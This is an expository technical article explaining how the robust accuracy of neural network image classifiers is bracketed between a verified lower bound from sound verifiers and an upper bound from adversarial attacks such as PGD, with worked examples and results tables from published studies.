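# Verified Lower Bounds and Attack Upper Bounds on the Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks

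## Robust accuracy and why it is reported as two numbers

The robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It measures how well a neural network withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them. The documentation for MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness* function shows a photograph of peppers that a network labels "bell pepper" before such a change and "pillow" after it. Ordinary test accuracy does not measure this weakness because it counts only answers on unaltered inputs.

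For most networks nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly, so papers report a lower bound and an upper bound instead. The lower bound comes from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer. The upper bound comes from attacks, programs that search for an allowed perturbation that leads to a wrong answer.

### What robust accuracy counts

Suppose a network gives an input one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Each test input x, with correct class y, has a perturbation set B(x) containing every input within the perturbation radius ε of x, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice in this literature, all pixels may change at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. Some definitions also require every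 pixel value to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

The margin at a point z of this set is

m(z) = (score of y at z) − (highest score of any other class at z).

A positive margin means a correct answer at z. Robustness depends on the worst point in the set:

m\*(x) = the smallest value of m(z) over all z in B(x).

The input x is robust if m\*(x) > 0. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), gives this test, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still uses it. Some papers define the margin as incorrect class minus correct class, which makes the worst-case margin of a robust input negative, so the sign is worth checking before comparing formulas.

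True robust accuracy is then

R = (number of test inputs with m\*(x) > 0) ÷ (number of test inputs).

R belongs to one network, one test set, one norm and one radius. Change any of them and it is a different quantity.

The perturbation set includes x itself, so an image counts toward R only if the network classifies it correctly both unperturbed and under every allowed perturbation. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports a small example that other researchers had solved by exact methods, with a 72-node network and ten images of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.05, an attacker could make the network misclassify six of the ten images, but the network already misclassified four of those six without any perturbation. R on the ten images is therefore 40%, although the perturbations caused only two of the errors.

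The opposite mistake is to count every input on which the network's answer never changes, even if that answer is wrong. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, therefore distinguish two certificates. One uses the true label and proves that the network is right throughout the set. The other uses the predicted label and proves only that the prediction stays the same. Only certificates for the true label count towards R.

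### Three verdicts on an input

An evaluation gives each test input one of three verdicts. Either a verifier has proved that m\*(x) is positive, or someone has found a point in B(x) that the network misclassifies, or neither has happened and the input is undecided. MathWorks labels these "verified", "violated" and "unproven".

The first verdict is reliable only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares an input robust when it is not. Most verifiers ensure this by computing a lower bound on m\*(x) and declaring the input robust only when that bound is positive. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes this in terms of diagnostic tests. A sound verifier has no false positives, but it does have false negatives, which are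 robust inputs that it fails to prove robust. Its output doesn't distinguish these from vulnerable inputs.

A verifier of this kind is incomplete. A complete verifier determines the sign of m\*(x) itself and would settle every input given unlimited time. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) makes the same distinction and notes that the literature usually shortens "sound and complete" to "complete".

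Computing robust accuracy exactly can take an impractical amount of time. Most of the networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. If every unit's state is fixed as either passing or blocking, the network is linear and the question becomes an easy linear program. The difficulty is that n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

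The original proof had gaps, but the theorem still holds. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that one component, which was supposed to force each input to be nearly 0 or nearly 1, also allowed every value in between. They replaced that component, repaired the other half of the argument, and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer.

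*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) extends the result to adversarial examples. For ReLU classifiers, deciding whether one exists near a given input is NP-complete, and the complementary problem, proving that none exists, is coNP-complete. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it once, but a proof of robustness has to cover the whole set of nearby inputs and may be enormous. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximation is hard for the ℓ1 norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons.

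These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. For larger networks, though, evaluators usually have to stop the verifier at a time limit, and any input it has not settled by then stays undecided unless an attack succeeds.

### Why the true value lies between the bounds

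Verified accuracy, V, is the share of test inputs that a sound verifier proves correct and robust. Attack accuracy, A, is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the attacks tried found no adversarial example. Robust accuracy, R, satisfies V ≤ R ≤ A because every input counted in V is also counted in R, and every input counted in R is also counted in A.

For each test input x, let v(x) = 1 if the verifier proves x robust, r(x) = 1 if x is robust, and a(x) = 1 if the network classifies x correctly and every attack tried on x fails. Each value is 0 otherwise.

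- If v(x) = 1, soundness gives r(x) = 1. So v(x) ≤ r(x).
- If r(x) = 1, the network is right everywhere in B(x), including at x, and there is nothing for an attack to find. So a(x) = 1, and r(x) ≤ a(x).

Averaging over the test set gives V ≤ R ≤ A. Since v(x) ≤ a(x), the difference a(x) − v(x) is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the attacks and the verifier both fail on x. A − V is therefore the share of test inputs left undecided.

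The proof requires only a sound verifier, attacks that stay inside B(x), and the same network, inputs and perturbation set for both bounds. It holds even if the attacks are weak and the verifier is loose. The proof also allows any number of verifiers and attacks. An input counts towards V if any sound verifier proves it robust, and is excluded from A if any attack succeeds on it. Maleki and Adibi ran two verifiers in sequence on a digit classifier whose attack accuracy was 48%. V rose from 22% with the more compute-intensive verifier alone to 36% with both, so the undecided share fell from 26 points to 12 with no change to the network.

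Take 1,000 test images with the following results.

| Outcome | Images | Counts towards V | Counts towards R | Counts towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified with no perturbation | 180 | no | no | no |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 130 | no | no | no |
| Proved robust | 610 | yes | yes | yes |
| Undecided | 80 | no | unknown | yes |

The verified lower bound V is 610 out of 1,000, or 61%. The attack upper bound A is 690 out of 1,000, or 69%, because it also counts the 80 undecided images. The robust accuracy R lies between these two bounds.

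The denominator of A is the whole test set. If an attack breaks 130 of the 820 correctly classified images, its success rate on those images is 15.9%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 84.1%, which is much higher than A because it leaves out the 180 images that the network misclassified before the attack. Those images count as failures in A.

The true value could lie anywhere in the interval, since all 80 undecided images could be robust, or none. Unlike a confidence interval, this one doesn't imply that the truth is most likely near the middle. The limited evidence available suggests that undecided images are weaker than verified ones. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang measured how close projected gradient descent (PGD) came to succeeding on each image. PGD is a standard attack that changes the input in small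 steps that lower the margin, while keeping it inside the perturbation set. The average margin left after the attack was 4.5 on images their verifier had certified and 1.2 on those it had not. They concluded that a stronger attack might break many of the uncertified images. This is a reason to expect R to be below A, but it doesn't show by how much.

Many papers report robust error, which is 100% minus R, instead of robust accuracy. This swaps the two bounds. In the example, robust error lies between 31% and 39%. The attack gives the lower bound because it found failures on 310 images, and the verifier gives the upper bound because it ruled out failure on only 610. The rule that "the verifier gives the lower bound" therefore holds only for accuracy. For both measures, the verifier gives the pessimistic number and the attack gives the optimistic one.

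### What a verifier delivers alone

MathWorks documents a run of its function on 500 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits. The code uses a radius of 0.1, but the accompanying sentence gives 0.01. The function classed 38 images as verified, 0 as violated and 462 as unproven.

V is 38 out of 500, or 7.6%. The documented algorithm bounds the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set and does not search for adversarial examples, so "0 violated" is not evidence that none exist. Given this output, R could be anywhere from 7.6% to 100%. Someone could therefore reject a robust network by mistaking 7.6% for its robust accuracy, or deploy a vulnerable one because the tool reported no violations.

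Another run in the same documentation adds an attack, PGD from 100 starting points, and tests a different network on 20 images at radius 0.01. It returned 4 verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven, which puts R between 20% and 35%. The sample is tiny, but the 13 violations lower the upper bound from 100% to 35%, which unproven verdicts cannot do.

### How the paired report began

Before 2018, most papers on defences reported only the upper bound from attacks. Researchers would show that known attacks failed against a new defence, and then a new attack would succeed and lower the bound. Wong and Kolter remark that many of the defences in papers at one leading conference were broken before the review period ended. The original figures were still valid upper bounds on R, but they were poor estimates of it.

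Two groups working at the same time reported a guaranteed bound alongside the error under attack. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network together with a certificate of its robustness. They wanted to compare the certified error with the true worst-case error, but the latter was too difficult to compute, so they used the error under PGD as a lower bound on it. Wong and Kolter did the same with a deeper convolutional network and listed the PGD error and the guaranteed bound in adjacent columns. (Their term for the guaranteed bound, "robust error", is one source of later confusion.) Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) made the format explicit in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. They defined robust test error as the largest error that perturbations within ε can cause, and reported a lower and an upper bound on it for every network. The table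 shows some of these early pairs, all for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Source | Network and training | Error, attack to verifier | Accuracy, V to A | Undecided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Two-layer, trained with its certificate | 15% to 35% | 65% to 85% | 20 |
| Wong and Kolter | Convolutional, ordinary training | 81.68% to 100% | 0% to 18.32% | 18.32 |
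| Wong and Kolter | Convolutional, trained with verifier bounds | 4.11% to 5.82% | 94.18% to 95.89% | 1.71 |
| Croce and colleagues | Convolutional, trained on attacked inputs | 3.0% to 100% | 0% to 97.0% | 97.0 |
| Croce and colleagues | Convolutional, Wong and Kolter's training | 4.4% to 4.4% | 95.6% to 95.6% | 0 |

The last two rows best show why both numbers should be reported. The network trained on attacked inputs has the higher attack accuracy, 97.0% against 95.6%, but a verified accuracy of 0%. Both figures are valid bounds, but together they don't determine which network is more robust. For the final network the two bounds are equal, so R is known exactly on the 1,000 images tested.

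An interval can also be wide because the verifier's bound is loose. In their second paper, Raghunathan and colleagues tested one network, trained on attacked inputs, with two verifiers. PGD showed that the network's error was at least 9%. A verifier based on linear programming gave an upper bound of 100%, which is true of any network, while their own verifier, based on semidefinite programming, gave an upper bound of 18%.

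## Computing the lower bound with a verifier

To compute verified accuracy, an evaluator runs a sound verifier on every test input and counts the inputs it proves robust. This procedure is the same for every verifier, but verifiers differ in how far their lower bounds fall below the worst-case margin m\*(x) and in how long they take.

1. Run the network on the unperturbed input. If the answer is wrong, count the input as not verified and move on.
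2. For each wrong class k, compute a lower bound on (score of y) − (score of k) over the whole perturbation set B(x).
3. Count the input as verified only if every one of these bounds is positive.
4. Count every other outcome as not verified, including a negative bound, a timeout and a solver that fails to converge.
5. Divide the verified count by the number of all test inputs.

With ten classes, there are nine bounds per image, and all nine must be positive to prove the image robust. Maleki and Adibi give an example with a handwritten 8 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A version of their verifier that used less computation gave positive bounds against eight of the nine wrong digits but −0.036 against the digit 2, so it did not prove the image robust. The full version raised that bound to 0.179 and completed the proof.

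Step 4 can only lower V, so V remains a valid lower bound. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an exact solver ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they used a method that needs less computation, and if both failed, they counted the image as attackable. On one of their networks the solver timed out on 58 of 10,000 images, which could lower V by at most 0.58 percentage points. Dropping those images from the denominator would have raised V, possibly above R.

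### Interval bounds

The simplest verifier computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer. Researchers call this interval bound propagation. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u. Their centre is μ = (l + u)/2 and their radius is r = (u − l)/2. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The layer's outputs then lie between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output range comes from applying it to the two ends.

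A toy network with one input and two ReLUs shows what this method loses. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the margin be

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The two ReLUs add up to |x|, so the smallest margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the input is robust. Interval propagation finds that x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1]. The last layer's interval has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives m ≥ −0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too low because it allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

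Gowal and colleagues estimate that computing interval bounds takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. They also recommend merging the last layer with the margin before bounding it. Suppose the correct class scores h and its rival scores h − 1, with h anywhere in [0, 2]. Bounding the two scores separately allows a margin as low as 0 − 1 = −1, whereas subtracting first gives exactly 1.

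### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each ReLU by straight lines in its own input, so that later layers can still use the connection between neurons. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU simply outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0, so neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is "unstable" and its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

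These three lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the bent graph of the ReLU. In the toy network l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is h ≤ ½(z + 1). Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

m ≥ 1.5 − ½(x + 1) − ½(−x + 1) = 0.5.

The terms in x cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. The verifier has now proved the input robust.

On a larger network, a verifier can pass all the triangles to a linear programming solver. Faster tools such as CROWN keep only one lower and one upper line per ReLU and work backwards from the output:

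- Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
- Replace each ReLU that has a negative weight by its upper line, and each one that has a positive weight by its lower line.
- Substitute the layer below and repeat until only the input is left.

The result is a bound m(x′) ≥ g·x′ + h for every x′ in the perturbation set. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, the smallest value of the right-hand side is g·x + h − ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

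The triangles need values of l and u for every hidden neuron. A verifier can get them from intervals, or run the backward procedure on each neuron as if it were the output, which is slower but gives tighter bounds. Solving a linear program takes even longer. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about five minutes per image for small networks on a four-core processor.

Linear relaxation isn't always exact. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−ε, ε], and two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The largest possible sum of the two outputs is 2ε. Intervals give an upper bound of 4ε, and triangles give 3ε. The triangle bound is still too high because each triangle constrains one neuron independently of the other.

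### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite programming can restrict neurons jointly. The equation h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot include. The semidefinite programming method of Raghunathan and colleagues therefore introduces a matrix P with one entry for every product of two variables, and rewrites the conditions as linear constraints on P.

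If the entries of P come from a real run of the network, P is the outer product of a vector with itself, so it has rank one. Requiring rank one would make the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, a weaker property that every such product has. This excludes no real run of the network, so the bound is sound. The requirement also links all the neurons, because it applies to the whole matrix.

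In the two-neuron example, the semidefinite bound is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, compared with 3ε from the triangles. On the toy network it gives 0.5, the exact answer. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that the advantage grows with size for a layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1. The linear bound on the sum of the layer's outputs is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the linear bound grows as d² and the semidefinite bound as d to the power 1.5. For a single ReLU, however, the triangle is at least as tight as the semidefinite constraint, so neither method is better on every network.

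But these methods are slow. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image, five times as long as with linear programming. Maleki and Adibi needed about 35 minutes per wrong class, so some images took more than five hours. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

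### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, no point within distance ε of x can have a margin below m(x) − Lε. The least compute-intensive way to find a valid L is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector's Euclidean length. ReLUs never increase the distance between two points, so the product doesn't need a factor for them.

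In the toy network, the first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the last has −1 and −1. Each layer has norm √2, so L = 2. The margin at the centre, x = 0, is 1.5, so the bound is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, the same as with intervals. The margin actually changes by at most 1 per unit of x, and L = 1 would have given the exact bound. Multiplying the norms assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can, which rarely happens.

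The calculation depends only on the network, so an evaluator does it once and then needs just one ordinary run of the network per test image. LipSDP, a more careful version, uses semidefinite programming to find a smaller L. On the networks that Chiu and colleagues tested, LipSDP took between 19 seconds and almost two hours per network, and its lower bound on robust accuracy was at most two percentage points higher than the bound from the simple product.

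### One network, five verified accuracies

Chiu and colleagues ran several verifiers on the same networks, and their results show how strongly V depends on the choice. The largest, ConvLarge, has about 65,000 neurons and classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the first 200 test images, at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, five verifiers gave these results:

- **2.5%** with α-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds and adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the result (47 seconds per image).
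- **5%** with β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, a way of splitting the problem into cases (289 seconds).
- **6%** with BICCOS, which also adds linear constraints called cutting planes (282 seconds).
- **47.5%** with LipNaive, which multiplies the layers' spectral norms (1.2 seconds for the whole network).
- **63.5%** with SDP-CROWN, the new method (73 seconds per image).

The network classified 74% of the images correctly without perturbation, and its attack accuracy under PGD was 72.5%. R therefore lies between 63.5% and 72.5%. With only α-CROWN, the interval for the same network, images and attack would have been 2.5% to 72.5%.

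The table gives the results for all nine networks, in percent.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | LipNaive | SDP-CROWN | Attack accuracy A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 1.5 | 36 | 38 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 7.5 | 20 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 55.5 |
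| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 6 | 17.5 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

A loose verifier can rank two networks in the wrong order. β-CROWN verified 3% of these 200 images as robust for CNN-B and 35.5% for CNN-C. But CNN-B is certainly more robust on these images, because SDP-CROWN verified 49.5% of them for CNN-B, while attacks reduced CNN-C's accuracy to 47%.

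The comparison favours LipNaive and SDP-CROWN because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant. This helps LipNaive directly, and it helps SDP-CROWN because that verifier uses spectral norms to bound the values in the hidden layers. Even so, SDP-CROWN proved fewer images than BICCOS on the MNIST MLP, the smallest network. On the same network, GCP-CROWN, a cutting-plane verifier related to BICCOS, proved 41%, and a full semidefinite relaxation proved 53%, one percentage point below the attack accuracy. The full relaxation took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

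### Why boxes are loose for ℓ2 balls

The CROWN family performs so poorly here largely because its lines for the ReLUs come from separate lower and upper limits for each neuron, which together describe a box. An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, but an ℓ2 ball is round, and in n dimensions the corners of the smallest box around it lie √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55.

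A small example adapted from Chiu and colleagues shows the effect on a margin. Let

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

for all points (x₁, x₂) within Euclidean distance 1 of the origin. The smallest margin is 1.5 − √2, or about 0.086, so the input is robust. Any ReLU can be written as ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, so the margin equals

1.5 − ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½(|x₁| + |x₂|).

Linear propagation keeps the term in x₁ + x₂ and replaces the last term with its worst value over the box, where |x₁| + |x₂| can reach 2. This gives m ≥ 0.5 − ½(x₁ + x₂). The method then minimises this bound over the disc, where x₁ + x₂ is at most √2, and obtains about −0.21, so the proof fails even though the final step used the right set.

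SDP-CROWN keeps the same slopes but computes the constant from the disc, where |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2. The bound becomes 1.5 − √2, which is exact. For a whole network, the method adds one adjustable parameter per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation adds roughly n² for a layer with n neurons. SDP-CROWN can therefore still run on ConvLarge. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a single layer and a ball centred at zero, the new constant can be up to √n times tighter.

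### The limit of per-neuron relaxation

Under the ℓ∞ norm the box is exact, but linear relaxation has another limit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) showed that most fast verifiers of the time replace each ReLU separately by a convex region, and that none of these can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. The same limit applies to verifiers that work with the dual problem, a standard reformulation in optimisation.

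Better optimisation could still help if practical tools fell well short of the best result the triangle relaxation allows. Salman and colleagues tested this by solving the relaxation to optimality, using separate linear programs to bound each hidden neuron. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their MNIST results for a network with two hidden layers, with errors converted to accuracies. The exact solver had a limit of one hour per image.

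| Training | ℓ∞ radius | V, fast linear bounds | V, best triangle relaxation | V, exact solver | A under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.94% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| With linear verifier bounds | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

In the adversarially trained network, perfect optimisation raised V by about 10 points and left a gap of 46 points. Weak attacks can't fully explain such gaps. At radius 0.02, the exact solver proved 86.52% of the images robust, while the best triangle relaxation proved only 73.59%. At least 12.9% of the test images are therefore robust, but no per-neuron relaxation can prove it.

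Salman and colleagues also measured the limit as a distance, by comparing the largest radius a verifier could prove with the smallest at which PGD succeeded, for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the verified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with linear verifier bounds. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the verified radius for all networks. The sample is small, and the true critical radius could lie anywhere between the verified and attack radii.

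Relaxing several neurons together helps but doesn't remove the limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even the best convex relaxation of whole layers, taken one layer at a time, is inexact for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first layer of a network maps the input set to a region that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over that region is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0, so a lower bound computed over a convex region cannot exceed 0. Mao and colleagues show that a verifier can recover the exact minimum by dividing the input set into suitable pieces, or by first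 adding ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged. Adding ReLUs does not work for per-neuron relaxations.

### Networks trained for one verifier

V also depends on how well the verifier suits the network's training. In certified training, the verifier's bound is part of the loss, so the weights move towards values for which that bound is tight. Another verifier may gain nothing from this. Raghunathan and colleagues tested three verifiers on three MNIST networks, using 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. In terms of accuracy, they found:

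| Verifier or attack | Trained with gradient bound | Trained with linear bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, gradient bound | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
| V, linear programming | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| V, semidefinite programming | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| A, PGD attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |

The gradient bound limits how steep the network's output can be anywhere in the input space, much like a Lipschitz bound, and applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The gradient bound and the linear bound each work on the network trained with that bound and almost fail on the network trained with the other. None of the three networks was trained with the semidefinite verifier, yet it proved at least 80% of the images robust for each.

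The linear verifier only has to approximate unstable ReLUs, so they explain much of its behaviour. Raghunathan and colleagues found that about 20% of the hidden units were unstable on a typical input in the network trained with the linear bound, compared with 75% in the one trained with the gradient bound.

A verification method that is usually looser can verify more images on a network trained for it. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares three verification methods on networks trained with interval bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval bounds verified 89.32% of the test images, CROWN verified 34.74%, and an older linear method, the convex adversarial polytope, verified 2.23%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 26.66%, 17.32% and 8.56%.

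Fast linear methods can give looser bounds than interval propagation because they keep only one lower line per ReLU. For an input z in [−1, 1], the convex adversarial polytope uses the line h ≥ ½z, which falls to −½ at z = −1, while interval propagation uses h ≥ 0. If the margin contains +h, intervals give the better bound. A linear program that keeps the whole triangle includes both constraints and is never looser than intervals, but it takes much longer.

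Intervals can come close to the best available V on networks trained with intervals. Gowal and colleagues compared intervals with their exact solver on such networks. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, V was 91.79% with intervals and 91.95% with the solver. The difference was larger for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where V was 44.12% with intervals and 50.02% with the solver.

### Combining verifiers

A proof from any sound verifier counts towards V, so an evaluator can take the union of the inputs that each of several verifiers proves robust. The combined V is at least the best single V and at most the sum of them all. Computing it requires each verifier's list of proved inputs, because the percentages don't show how much the lists overlap. Proofs from different verifiers can also be combined for a single image. If one verifier proves the margin positive against five of the wrong classes and another does so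 against the remaining four, the image is robust. But if rounding errors cause even one verifier to accept false proofs, the combined figure is invalid.

Maleki and Adibi apply this union rule in a cascade, running the verifier that needs the least compute first and passing only the unproved images to the next. They raised V from 22% to 36% on a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden units, trained with a gradient bound, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. Semidefinite programming alone proved 22%, and linear programming alone proved 14%. The combined figure is exactly the sum, so the two methods proved no images in common. This is surprising for two methods that address the same problem, but Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge.

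The attack accuracy for this network is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives it as 48%, which was used to compute the 12-point gap in the previous section. The detailed results list a PGD success rate of 58% at this radius, which would make A 42% and the undecided share only 6 points.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper lists identical semidefinite accuracies and running times for two different networks at all four radii, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. At radius 0.1, it reports that linear programming proved 42% of the images robust for the gradient-trained network, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues, who supplied the design, reported 3%. The union rule follows from logic regardless of these numbers, but the size of the gain depends on them.

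A cascade saves more time when the faster verifier proves more images robust. For a network trained with linear bounds, at radius 0.1, linear programming proved 82% of the images robust and left 18% for the semidefinite solver. This cut the average time per image from 329 minutes to 59, and the semidefinite solver raised V from 82% to 88%. For the gradient-trained network at radius 0.25, linear programming proved so few images robust that the average time fell only from 156 minutes to 134.

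## Computing the upper bound with attacks

To compute attack accuracy, an evaluator runs one or more attacks on every test input that the network classifies correctly and counts the inputs on which every attack fails. The result, A, is always a valid upper bound on R, but it is close to R only if the attacks are good.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks choose a loss that rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer, then change the pixels to raise it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Under the ℓ∞ norm, projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

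1. Start at the input x, or at a random point of the perturbation set B(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into B(x) by clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Run the network. Stop if the answer is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2 until the step limit.

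As a formula, with L for the loss,

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ).

For the ℓ2 norm, the attack divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) used α = ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image, a limit other researchers had long recommended. On the twelve robust networks tested, the median successful attack took only two or three steps, but some images needed far more. Nearly all the computation therefore goes into images the attack never breaks.

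Much of that effort is wasted, because PGD with a fixed step often cycles through the same few points on the edge of the perturbation set. Each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as it returns to an earlier point. On one large ImageNet network, this cut the number of steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million and left A unchanged at 58.15%. An evaluator can use the saved steps to run the attack from new starting points.

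### Starting points and target classes

The toy network from the previous section shows why the starting point matters. Replace its constant 1.5 by b = 0.9, so that the margin is

m = 0.9 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 0.9 − |x|

for x in [−1, 1]. The test input is x = 0, and the attack uses −m as its loss. At x = 0 both ReLUs receive exactly zero, where standard software sets their gradient to zero. The attack computes a step of zero, stays where it is for all 1,000 steps, and reports that the input survived.

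A random start avoids this. From x = 0.3 with a step of 0.25, the attack moves to 0.55, 0.80 and then 1.05, which the projection clips to 1. The margin there is −0.1, so the input isn't robust. Any negative start leads to x = −1, where the margin is also −0.1.

One random start isn't always enough. Suppose the margin were 0.9 − ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x). Positive starts would still reach x = 1 and succeed, but negative starts would stop at x = −1 with a margin of 0.4, so half of all starts would fail. Evaluators therefore restart the attack from several random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. If a single start succeeds with probability q, then k independent starts all fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. With ten starts, this is about 0.1% for q = ½ but about 90% for q = 0.01.

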